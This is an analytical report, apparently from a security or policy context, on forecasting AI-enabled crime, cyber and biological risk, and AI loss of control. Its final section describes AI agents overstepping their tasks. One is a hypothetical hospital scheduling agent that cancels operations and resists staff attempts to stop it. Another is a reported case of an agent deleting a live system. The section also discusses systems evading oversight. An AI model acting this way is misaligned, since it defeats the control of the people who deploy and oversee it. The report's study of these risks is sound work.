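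Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment. Gangs now rely more on threatening to publish stolen data. Europol counted more than 120 ransomware brands in 2025 and says attacks rose steadily. The number of brands is a poor measure of the number of gangs, because gangs often rename themselves. Leaked code and AI tools for assembling it make new brands easier to launch.

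Officials sometimes attribute a particular attack to AI without explaining how they know. Corder (2025), in *Europol warns AI is making organized crime ‘more precise and devastating’*, reports that a Polish interior ministry official said AI had boosted a cyberattack that stopped a hospital's work for hours. To use that case as evidence, an analyst would need to know what AI had done that ordinary hacking tools could not.

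### Networks run entirely by AI

The most quoted forecast in the 2025 organised crime assessment is that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". It directly follows a passage on how criminals automate phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. That passage describes current practice, but the assessment gives no date, probability or supporting case for the forecast. Like the robots in Europol's scenarios for 2035, these networks are a possibility to consider rather than something police have found.

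The 2026 assessment makes three different statements about AI agents in crime. The chapter on fraud calls the use of agents "a developing driver". The list of key developments says that criminals' adoption of agents "is set to" raise the threat from fraud to unprecedented levels. The closing outlook says that cybercriminals have "already begun" to use systems that can carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement, but gives no example.

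Even the outlook is a weaker claim than it appears. A gang can use a system capable of running a whole fraud and still choose the targets and collect the money itself. A network with no people in it would need another way to do the physical work that Europol describes, such as carrying SIM cards across borders and turning cryptocurrency into cash.

An investigator could act on a narrower claim, such as "By the end of 2028, police in an EU country will seize a server on which AI agents spent a month choosing victims, defrauding them and moving the proceeds without human instructions." This claim could turn out to be wrong, and officers can use it to decide which logs to preserve when they seize a server.

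### A 2020 ranking of future AI crimes

Some forecasts of AI crime are now old enough to compare with events. In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London published *AI-enabled future crime*, the result of a two-day workshop with 31 people from universities, companies, the police, government and security agencies. The participants considered 20 crimes that might occur in the following 15 years. They judged each by the harm it would do, the criminal's profit or other gain, how easy it would be to carry out, and how hard it would be to stop.

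"AI-enabled future crime" ranks audio and video impersonation as the most concerning crime. It places five others in the group of highest concern: using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. The crimes of least concern include "burglar bots", small robots that would enter homes through letterboxes or cat flaps.

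Impersonation, the first choice, and tailored phishing were both good choices. In 2020 few police officers had seen a fraud that used a cloned voice, but Europol now treats impersonation as a routine part of fraud. Blackmail has grown, though much of it relies on stolen company data and on pictures that children were manipulated into sending. Driverless vehicles have not become a common weapon, even though there are now many more of them.

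The workshop ranked AI-driven hacking only in the middle group, which looks too low given what the UK's cyber agency now says. Its list of 20 headings did not include synthetic child abuse material, now one of the best-documented AI crimes. A police force that had planned only from the list would have left its child protection team badly prepared, even though the list would have served its fraud team well.

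The ranking cannot be checked against events the way a set of probabilities can, because a crime could rank high for being very harmful even if it was unlikely. This may explain why driverless vehicles ranked high. The 15-year period has also not ended. A planner who repeated the exercise would learn more by publishing the four scores separately and adding a probability and a date for each crime.

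### The UK cyber assessment to 2027

The NCSC attaches official probability terms to its judgements, which makes them easier to check than Europol's. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) covers intrusion into computer systems and leaves out most fraud.

Several later sources are relevant to criminal misuse of AI. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported a warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, in November 2026. The NCSC announced the warning itself in *Cyber chief*. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarizes what the AI company Anthropic has learned from misuse of its models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives test results from the AI Security Institute, a UK government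 body that evaluates AI models.

The table sets the NCSC's six key judgements, and one more from the body of the assessment, against the evidence available by December 2026.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Later evidence | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make parts of intrusion more effective, so attacks will become more frequent and intense (almost certain) | Europol reports a steady rise in ransomware in 2025, but Horne expects the big increase in the months ahead | Direction probably right, AI's share unknown |
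| A divide will open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many that do not (almost certain) | The NCSC says "tech on the cheap" has left UK organisations exposed | Plausible, but the NCSC set no measure of the divide |
| Critical systems may become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag (realistic possibility) | The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years | The agency is more worried, but this is a new forecast and not a result |
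| AI tools will give more kinds of attacker the ability to intrude (highly likely) | Mishcon de Reya reports low-skilled attackers working at the level of much more capable ones | Well supported |
| AI in the UK's technology gives attackers more to attack (almost certain) | Organisations have continued to adopt AI | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| Poor security will give attackers more chances to misuse AI systems (almost certain) | None needed | True almost by definition |
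| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish will not arrive by 2027 (their arrival is "unlikely") | AISI finds that models' ability to complete cyber tasks alone is growing faster than before | The judgement under most strain |

The judgement about automation matters most to defenders, because an attacker who needs no skilled staff can attack many more targets at once. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a roughly sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, which is less than threefold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

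These results do not show that the NCSC was wrong. "Unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance on the British scale, so such an attack could happen without discrediting the estimate. Europol's claim about entire criminal workflows might describe simple fraud, while the NCSC was writing about "advanced" attacks, a term it did not define. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year. But an analyst making the judgement today should not simply copy the word "unlikely". In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

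Two judgements outside the table have done better. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would strengthen existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Horne agreed in November 2026, when he warned that the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. All of this evidence comes from the agency that made the original judgement, so an outside check would be more persuasive.

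The NCSC also judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from using AI to find software flaws and write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, had instead predicted that AI would help attackers mainly with social engineering, manipulating people into revealing information or letting an attacker in. The report predicted only "minimal uplift" for organised criminals in malicious software and exploits.

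In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC said that it assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI with a transformative effect on society, and that this assumption should stay under review. Because the NCSC stated this assumption, readers could tell what news should make them revisit the assessment. Many public warnings about AI don't include a statement like this.

Press reports are a poor substitute for the agency's wording. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, describes AI malware as "likely" to hit UK infrastructure by 2028, while Martin quotes the agency's use of "highly likely" in a judgement about AI-powered malware. On the British scale, "likely" means 55 to 75% and "highly likely" means 80 to 90%. A water company deciding how much to spend on security needs the agency's original sentence.

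### More flaws found, but no matching rise in attacks

Software companies are finding far more flaws in their products than before. Martin reports that officials see this surge as evidence that AI is transforming both attack and defence. Horne said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that AI was helping people find and fix them faster than ever. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of these flaws.

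A surge in discovered software flaws does not necessarily lead to a surge in cybercrime. Criminals still have to want to use a flaw, write a working exploit and find a victim who has not installed the fix. Many will not bother, because a gang with one reliable way into company networks does not need others.

The danger can grow even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of flaws. If they exploit 1% of recorded flaws and the total rises from 50,000 to 100,000, the number of exploited flaws rises from 500 to 1,000. Defenders then have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, and have to find them among twice as many unexploited ones.

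Whether exploitation appears to have risen also depends on what analysts count. A tally of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, whether criminals use it against one company or 10,000, so the tally can stay flat while attacks increase. Exploitation may also lag behind discovery. For example, criminals may not exploit a flaw found in November until the new year.

The surge partly reflects good work by defenders. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. Faster discovery therefore does little for a company that installs updates every three months, and may greatly help its attackers. The company's security manager should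 first patch the flaws that criminals are known to exploit, then start installing the other updates sooner.

### From attack stages to expected losses

To estimate how much crime a new AI capability will lead to, an analyst has to estimate how many criminals will use it, how often, how successfully and with how much harm to victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

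The method starts with a scenario, such as ransomware attacks by a certain kind of criminal group. It divides the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. It then estimates the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases, data about current attackers and an expert's review. This baseline has four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying them gives the expected loss per year.

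The researchers then ask how AI changes each part. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, with three stages for simplicity.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then running malicious software | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking or stealing the data | 50% | 50% |
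| Loss from a successful attack | €400,000 | €440,000 |
| Expected loss each year | €20 million | €59.4 million |

Without AI, an attempt has a 5% chance of success (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The groups make 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the victims lose €20 million. With AI, the chance of success is 7.5%, and 135 of 1,800 attempts succeed. The expected loss almost triples, although no single factor in the estimate grows by more than half.

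Murray and colleagues tie their estimates of the real changes to two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI. An expert supposes that criminals have an AI system that can complete tasks up to a certain difficulty, then estimates how many groups would attack or how often an attempt would succeed. The expert also gives a range to show how uncertain the estimate is.

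Nine cybersecurity experts estimated quantities and probabilities for one scenario in a two-round Delphi exercise, with a discussion between rounds. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The number of people who will attempt an attack is also hard to estimate, as it is with terrorism.

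A computer then picks a value for each part from an expert's ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Combining the results for all the experts gives a spread of possible losses, which keeps their disagreements visible. In the example, if AI might lead each group to make from 20 to 60 attempts, the expected loss could be from about €40 million to €119 million, a range that a single figure of €59.4 million would not show.

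Expert panels are slow, so the researchers also had language models play the experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities and gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. Narrower ranges do not make the estimates better informed. If simulated experts replace human ones, a minister could see a more precise figure based on less knowledge.

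In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than at baseline. None of the four parts accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

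The method also makes it easier to learn from mistakes. If a model predicted 50% more attempts and no change in the success rate, but incident reports later showed that attempts were flat and successes had risen, the analyst would know which estimates to correct. Data on attempts would be the weakest, because companies often do not notice a failed attack or see no reason to report it. Once AI systems can complete every task in a benchmark, researchers need harder tests to keep the estimates up to date.

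## Assessing attacks that have no precedent, such as AI-assisted biological attack

Researchers who model ransomware can start from past attacks and then estimate what AI would change, but an AI-assisted biological attack, the misuse that most worries the head of MI5, has no precedent. The lack of cases is evidence, but it is weak. If the chance of such an attack had been 50% a year since chatbots became widely available about four years ago, the probability of seeing none in that time would be about 6%. At 10% a year it would be 66%, and at 0.1% a year almost 100%. The absence of attacks therefore counts against the highest estimates, but a planner cannot tell from it whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

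Biological attacks without AI are a partial precedent. In October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism from the US military academy at West Point, reports that the letters greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. A biological attack can evidently change a government's thinking even if it kills few people. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the five deaths don't indicate how many people a contagious disease might kill.

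### What an attacker would need

An analyst can split the question into five requirements. The attacker must intend to cause mass harm through disease, know how to do it, have the practical skill for the laboratory work, obtain the materials, and deliver the biological agent to the victims.

Each part of the assessment needs its own evidence. Investigators learn about intent from what people say and do, as Juelich did when former Boko Haram members mentioned mass-casualty weapons. Researchers can test knowledge by questioning AI models, but they have to watch people work in a laboratory to test skill. Suppliers may notice a strange order for materials. Delivery is the hardest part to study openly, because a good published study could help an attacker.

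Experts disagree about which of these barriers AI lowers. Constantin reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is more immediately concerned about states and well-resourced groups than about beginners. Lentzos thinks AI "amplifies expertise that is already there", and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain big barriers. Kempkey and colleagues also think major barriers limit how severe an AI-planned attack would be, but they warn that the true effect could be lower than they assess or significantly higher, particularly for biological terrorism.

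Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A novice with perfect instructions will still fail if this knowledge matters a great deal, but may succeed if it matters less or if a chatbot can explain why an experiment went wrong, as a supervisor would.

How much AI increases the threat depends partly on whom it helps. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a biological attack. Five are trained biologists, two of whom could do the laboratory work, and the other 95 know no biology. If AI explains the science to all 95 and one of them can then do the laboratory work, the number of capable people rises from two to three. If AI instead helps only the biologists, so that four of the five can do the work, the number rises to four. An analyst who counted only the people with the necessary knowledge would report an increase from five to 100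 in the first case and no increase in the second.

If Lentzos is right, intelligence services should concentrate on states and on groups that can recruit scientists, but if AI mainly helps beginners, tip-offs from suppliers and worried relatives become more important.

### What the uplift studies measured

In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. Teams of researchers played hostile groups and planned an attack in a realistic scenario. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to whether their plans were viable. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), who describe the exercise in *Dark Speculation*, ask whether the same teams might later have settled on a deadlier weapon. The exercise also stopped at the planning stage, so it could not show whether anyone could have carried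 out the attack.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI-driven biology, tested practical skill in a randomised controlled trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. About half the novices, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use several AI models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Everyone received the materials they needed but only minimal instructions.

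Before the results came in, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The table shows the share of novices who completed all three core tasks and the median predictions, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

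| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Prediction, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were almost equal in size, the percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial is good evidence against the large uplift that most forecasters expected in 2025, but only weak evidence against a doubling. If 27% of the AI group had succeeded, as the median forecaster expected, that would have been about 21 people, and the benefit would have been obvious. If ten had succeeded, twice as many as without AI, the difference would still not have reached the usual threshold for significance.

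The virologists did worst at predicting how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Yet their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. By that measure, the virologists were closer to AI's actual effect. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them noisy.

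The trial also did not test Lentzos's claim, because none of the participants was an expert whose abilities AI could amplify. Active Site supplied the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and it did not study delivery. A real attacker might also take longer than eight weeks. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and today's are much more capable. An analyst can use the trial as a baseline for a repeat with current models, but not as evidence of what those models can do.

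### A capability that arrived years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study that Williams, Righetti and colleagues published in July 2025. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had a doctorate, and 22 top generalist forecasters. Each respondent estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents then estimated it again for each of 13 AI capabilities, assuming that AI had reached that capability by early 2026.

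The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers diagnosing what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar estimates.

A minister deciding how much to spend on vaccines would need the numbers, because official probability terms would hide this fivefold increase. On the British scale, 0.3% and 1.5% are both a "remote chance", and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%. Yet if the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher one.

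Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. But when FRI checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

The risk may not now be 1.5%, even though the median expert said it would be if this happened. Someone who expects a capability in the 2030s and has to imagine it in 2026 may also imagine that AI has advanced faster in every other way, but the capability arrived without all of those advances. The experts may also have overestimated how well the test measures danger, since models of about the same age did not help Active Site's novices in the laboratory.

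The 77 people who predicted the trial's result provide a partial check, because FRI surveyed them after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that the experts had described, even though their question covered more outcomes (at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). The comparison is imperfect because the two panels had different members, and some in the later panel may have read the earlier study and started from its figure.

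Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, even though the two medians agree. In the later panel, a quarter of the estimates were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, as human-caused, so a counterterrorism analyst who quoted 0.3% as the chance of an attack would overstate the forecasters' estimate.

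Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The spread of estimates narrowed considerably. But the participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved their estimates towards the group's for that reason.

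Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how future trial results would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the novices in the trial succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. An analyst can use these answers to decide what a new trial's result would mean before it is reported. The forecasters expected little change, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

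In these studies, experts expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. They underestimated AI in the first case and overestimated it in the second, so the studies do not show whether experts are generally too worried about AI or not worried enough. An analyst who knew about only one of these mistakes would adjust the other forecast in the wrong direction.

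Forecasters can also estimate how much safeguards would reduce the risk. In the 2025 study, the experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their most advanced models closed and protected them from jailbreaking (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A minister could order the screening without first settling how much AI helps novices. The precise figures deserve less trust, because the experts, oddly, thought a high score on a written test was at least as dangerous as half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus.

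### Nine predictions about the first major attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* on 15 October 2026. Unlike an analyst's pre-mortem, which starts from a mistaken judgement, it starts from an imagined attack. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Juelich also conducted the Boko Haram interviews, so the pre-mortem and those interviews are not fully independent sources.

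In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use similar thresholds. He expects that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model, which its developer has not published for others to download.

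An attack in which the terrorists relied on a well-safeguarded closed model would count against that expectation. But after an attack, almost everyone will think the model's safeguards were poor, because they failed. The expectation can only be tested if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand. The definition could be, for example, that testers got dangerous answers from the model in more than 5% of attempts before the attack.

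The phrase "AI-enabled" also needs a definition. If any use of AI counts, the first major event could be one in which AI made no difference. If the phrase covers only attacks that required AI, investigators must determine what the attacker could have done without it, the same question raised by the Delhi bombing.

An attack with ordinary weapons would fall outside the nine predictions. Suppose Boko Haram commanders used a chatbot to plan a raid that killed 60 people. The raid would pass Casper's threshold for harm, but it would not be a cyber, biological or chemical attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists mostly use guns and bombs, so this is sensible advice for preventing the next attack, though the pre-mortem's narrower scope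 makes sense if the priority is preventing the worst attack.

Nobody can score predictions about a first attack until it happens, which also limits their value. Ten years without an attack would not refute a prediction that gave no date. An attack would settle all nine predictions at once, so nine correct predictions would be weaker evidence of forecasting skill than nine correct predictions about separate events. Evidence of AI use could also be easier to find for closed models, because a company can search its records for an attacker's conversations, while an open-weight model run on a private computer may leave traces only on that computer.

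Foiled plots would provide evidence before an attack succeeds. If police stopped five serious biological plots and found that all five groups had relied on well-protected commercial models, Casper should become less confident in his expectation. Officers can help by recording which model and version a suspect used and whether its safeguards were intact. Casper says the exercise is meant to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion so that it does not happen again. That discussion would be useful even if many of the predictions were wrong.

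### Writing scenarios and then pricing them

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, starts from what it calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It divides catastrophic events into three groups: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on past cases covers only the first group.

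Their remedy has three steps, which an institution would repeat indefinitely:

1. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely each event is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into a summary of the total risk.

The mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

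X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events occur at a constant average rate and the loss from each does not depend on how many occur, the expected loss is the rate multiplied by the time and the average loss. An event with a rate of 0.3% a year and an average cost of $1 trillion has an expected cost of $3 billion a year. The actual cost would be zero in almost every year and ruinous in the rest, which is why Carpenter and colleagues also want a full range of outcomes. Someone who relied only on past cases would put both the rate and the expected cost at zero.

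Suppose the true expected cost of all AI catastrophes is $100 million a year: $20 million from events that have happened before, $30 million from imagined ones and $50 million from unimagined ones. An estimate from past cases gives $20 million. If underwriters price the imagined events correctly, the estimate rises to $50 million, and each new scenario can bring it closer to $100 million. But if they overprice the imagined events tenfold, at $300 million, the estimate becomes $320 million, which is further from the true cost than the estimate from past cases alone. The method's value therefore depends on how accurately underwriters can price events they have never seen.

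Assessing an attack that has never happened has a partial precedent in American terrorism insurance law, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In 2024 the government asked about a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

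The insurance exercise deals only with the easier half of the problem, which is estimating the damage. The government tells insurers to assume the bomb has gone off and asks what the damage would cost. Insurers can answer because they know what buildings are worth and how many people work in them, and they don't have to estimate how likely anyone is to plant the bomb. For a biological attack, insurers could similarly help estimate the cost of closed businesses and medical care, but they have no special knowledge of terrorists' intent or laboratory skills. Intelligence analysts and biologists would have to assess those, and the Active Site trial showed how wrong experts can be about skills.

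### Do these exercises create the fear they measure?

One objection is that people asked how likely an attack is will give a higher answer if they have first been told a frightening story about it. In *The Day After 2* (2026), Sean Lawson, a critic of official disaster scenarios, makes a related complaint about cyberattack exercises. He says that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of a threat, and that serious people's worry then becomes another reason to worry. His examples include a RAND exercise published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the current war.

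The Iran case shows that a scenario can be wrong about what matters, but not that planning for it was a mistake, and Lawson agrees that people should make contingency plans. His more serious argument, in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), is that stories of technological doom in the late 1990s helped to distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamic extremist terrorism. CTC Sentinel instead emphasises that senior Bush officials were so preoccupied with hostile states that they discounted al-Qaeda.

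If agencies refuse to write scenarios, officials will still imagine vivid attacks, but they will take them from films and the latest news. The anthrax letters killed five people and strongly affected one president's thinking. Another, Ronald Reagan, wrote in his diary that a television film, *The Day After*, had helped to change his views on nuclear war.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the people who write the stories independent of the underwriters who price them. This offers some protection, because a writer who wants a scenario to seem important cannot choose its probability. They also recommend working on several types of risk at once, and they expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism, because underwriters can give a detailed but implausible story a low probability. But the underwriters still read the story, which Carpenter and colleagues want to be rich in detail. Detail about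 causes gives underwriters steps to check, but it can also make the attack seem more probable, as it can in any scenario with many steps.

FRI's surveys provide some evidence that estimates are not simply a product of the story. The forecasters had to imagine an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths, yet many lowered their estimates when the trial's result was less alarming than they had expected. But the surveys had no comparison group that answered without imagining an outbreak, so they do not show whether the initial estimates were the right size.

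A simple check is to ask underwriters for the total risk before they read any scenarios. Suppose they first put the yearly chance of any major biological attack at 0.3%, then read ten mutually exclusive scenarios and give each a chance of 0.2%. The total is now 2%, almost seven times their first estimate. Lawson could say that the stories had frightened the underwriters. Carpenter could say that the stories had reminded them of forgotten routes to an attack, which is what the method is supposed to do.

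An experiment could test whether scenarios raise underwriters' estimates because they are vivid or because they are informative. Researchers would randomly divide underwriters into three groups and ask them all how likely the same type of attack is. The first group would get a one-sentence description. The second would also get details that don't affect the likelihood, such as the street and the weather. The third would get the sentence and a plausible account of how the attackers might overcome a barrier. If the street and the weather raised the estimate, vividness would be distorting it. If only the account of the barrier raised it, the underwriters would probably have learned something. Until analysts have such a result, they can at least give ministers the estimates from both before and after the scenarios.

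## Assessing loss of control, a threat with no human adversary

A biological attack needs an attacker, so an analyst can ask who would want to carry one out and look for people who are trying. In a loss of control, an AI system does harm that nobody told it to do, so there may be no suspect to watch or arrest.

### What counts as loss of control

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations, and one morning 200 operations are missing from the list. There are at least four possible explanations.

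| | What happened | Did a person want the harm? | Can anyone readily stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A resentful manager told the agent to cancel the operations | Yes | Yes, the hospital can block the manager |
| Hacked system | An outsider took over the agent and is demanding money | Yes | Yes, the outsider can |
| Malfunction | The agent misread a date and cleared the wrong week | No | Yes, staff can switch it off |
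| Loss of control | The agent had the task of shortening waiting times, removed the slowest operations, and carried on after staff tried to stop it | No | No |

All four cases look the same on the first morning, but whether the hospital is facing loss of control depends on the last column. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". In the hacking case, the hospital has lost control of its agent but the hacker has gained it, so police can still look for a person.

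*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six ways AI causes harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from how an organisation integrates AI. Loss of control is not on the list, and is probably best understood as a condition that several of the six can lead to.

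The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper house, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. It is passive when people stop overseeing a system properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it too much. It is active when the system itself undermines human control. The hospital's staff would have lost control passively if they had approved the agent's list every day for a year without reading it.

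Real cases are often harder to classify than the hospital's. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was supposed to fix a routine fault in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They treat this as an early example of loss of control. It is closer to a malfunction, because engineers could restore the service within hours, but the agent did go far beyond its task.

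A criminal might deliberately build an agent that nobody, including the criminal, can switch off. The Lords Library counts this as active loss of control even though a person intended it. It is also misuse, and police would need to treat it as both, because arresting the criminal would normally end the harm but here the agent would keep running.

Bollinger and colleagues also cite reports of military officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. The officers could have refused, so they formally kept control. But an officer who has twenty seconds and no access to the system's reasoning has little basis for refusing. An analyst who asks only whether a human approved each decision would miss this passive loss of control.

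Bollinger and colleagues point out that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. A definition that wide would cover more events than any agency could investigate, and almost none would matter to national security. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore grade events by severity. A "deviation" causes limited harm, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. By this standard, the Amazon outage was a deviation.

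*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. This matters to planners because a response team is useful only if control can be regained. Otherwise, the only protection is whatever people built beforehand, such as systems an AI could not easily attack.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. An agency that adopts the scale should decide whether one of these signs is enough for level 4, because a 13-hour outage is measurable harm and could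 by itself raise the warning from level 2 to level 4.

### How it entered security briefings

Governments were discussing loss of control before MI5 mentioned it in public. The countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 signed a declaration that named "unintended issues of control" as a source of substantial risk. In February 2025 China published a national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) interprets this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That is plausible, but the listing does not show whether they were thinking of loss of control or of attacks by people.

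In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Holden, 2025). He said that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm", and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

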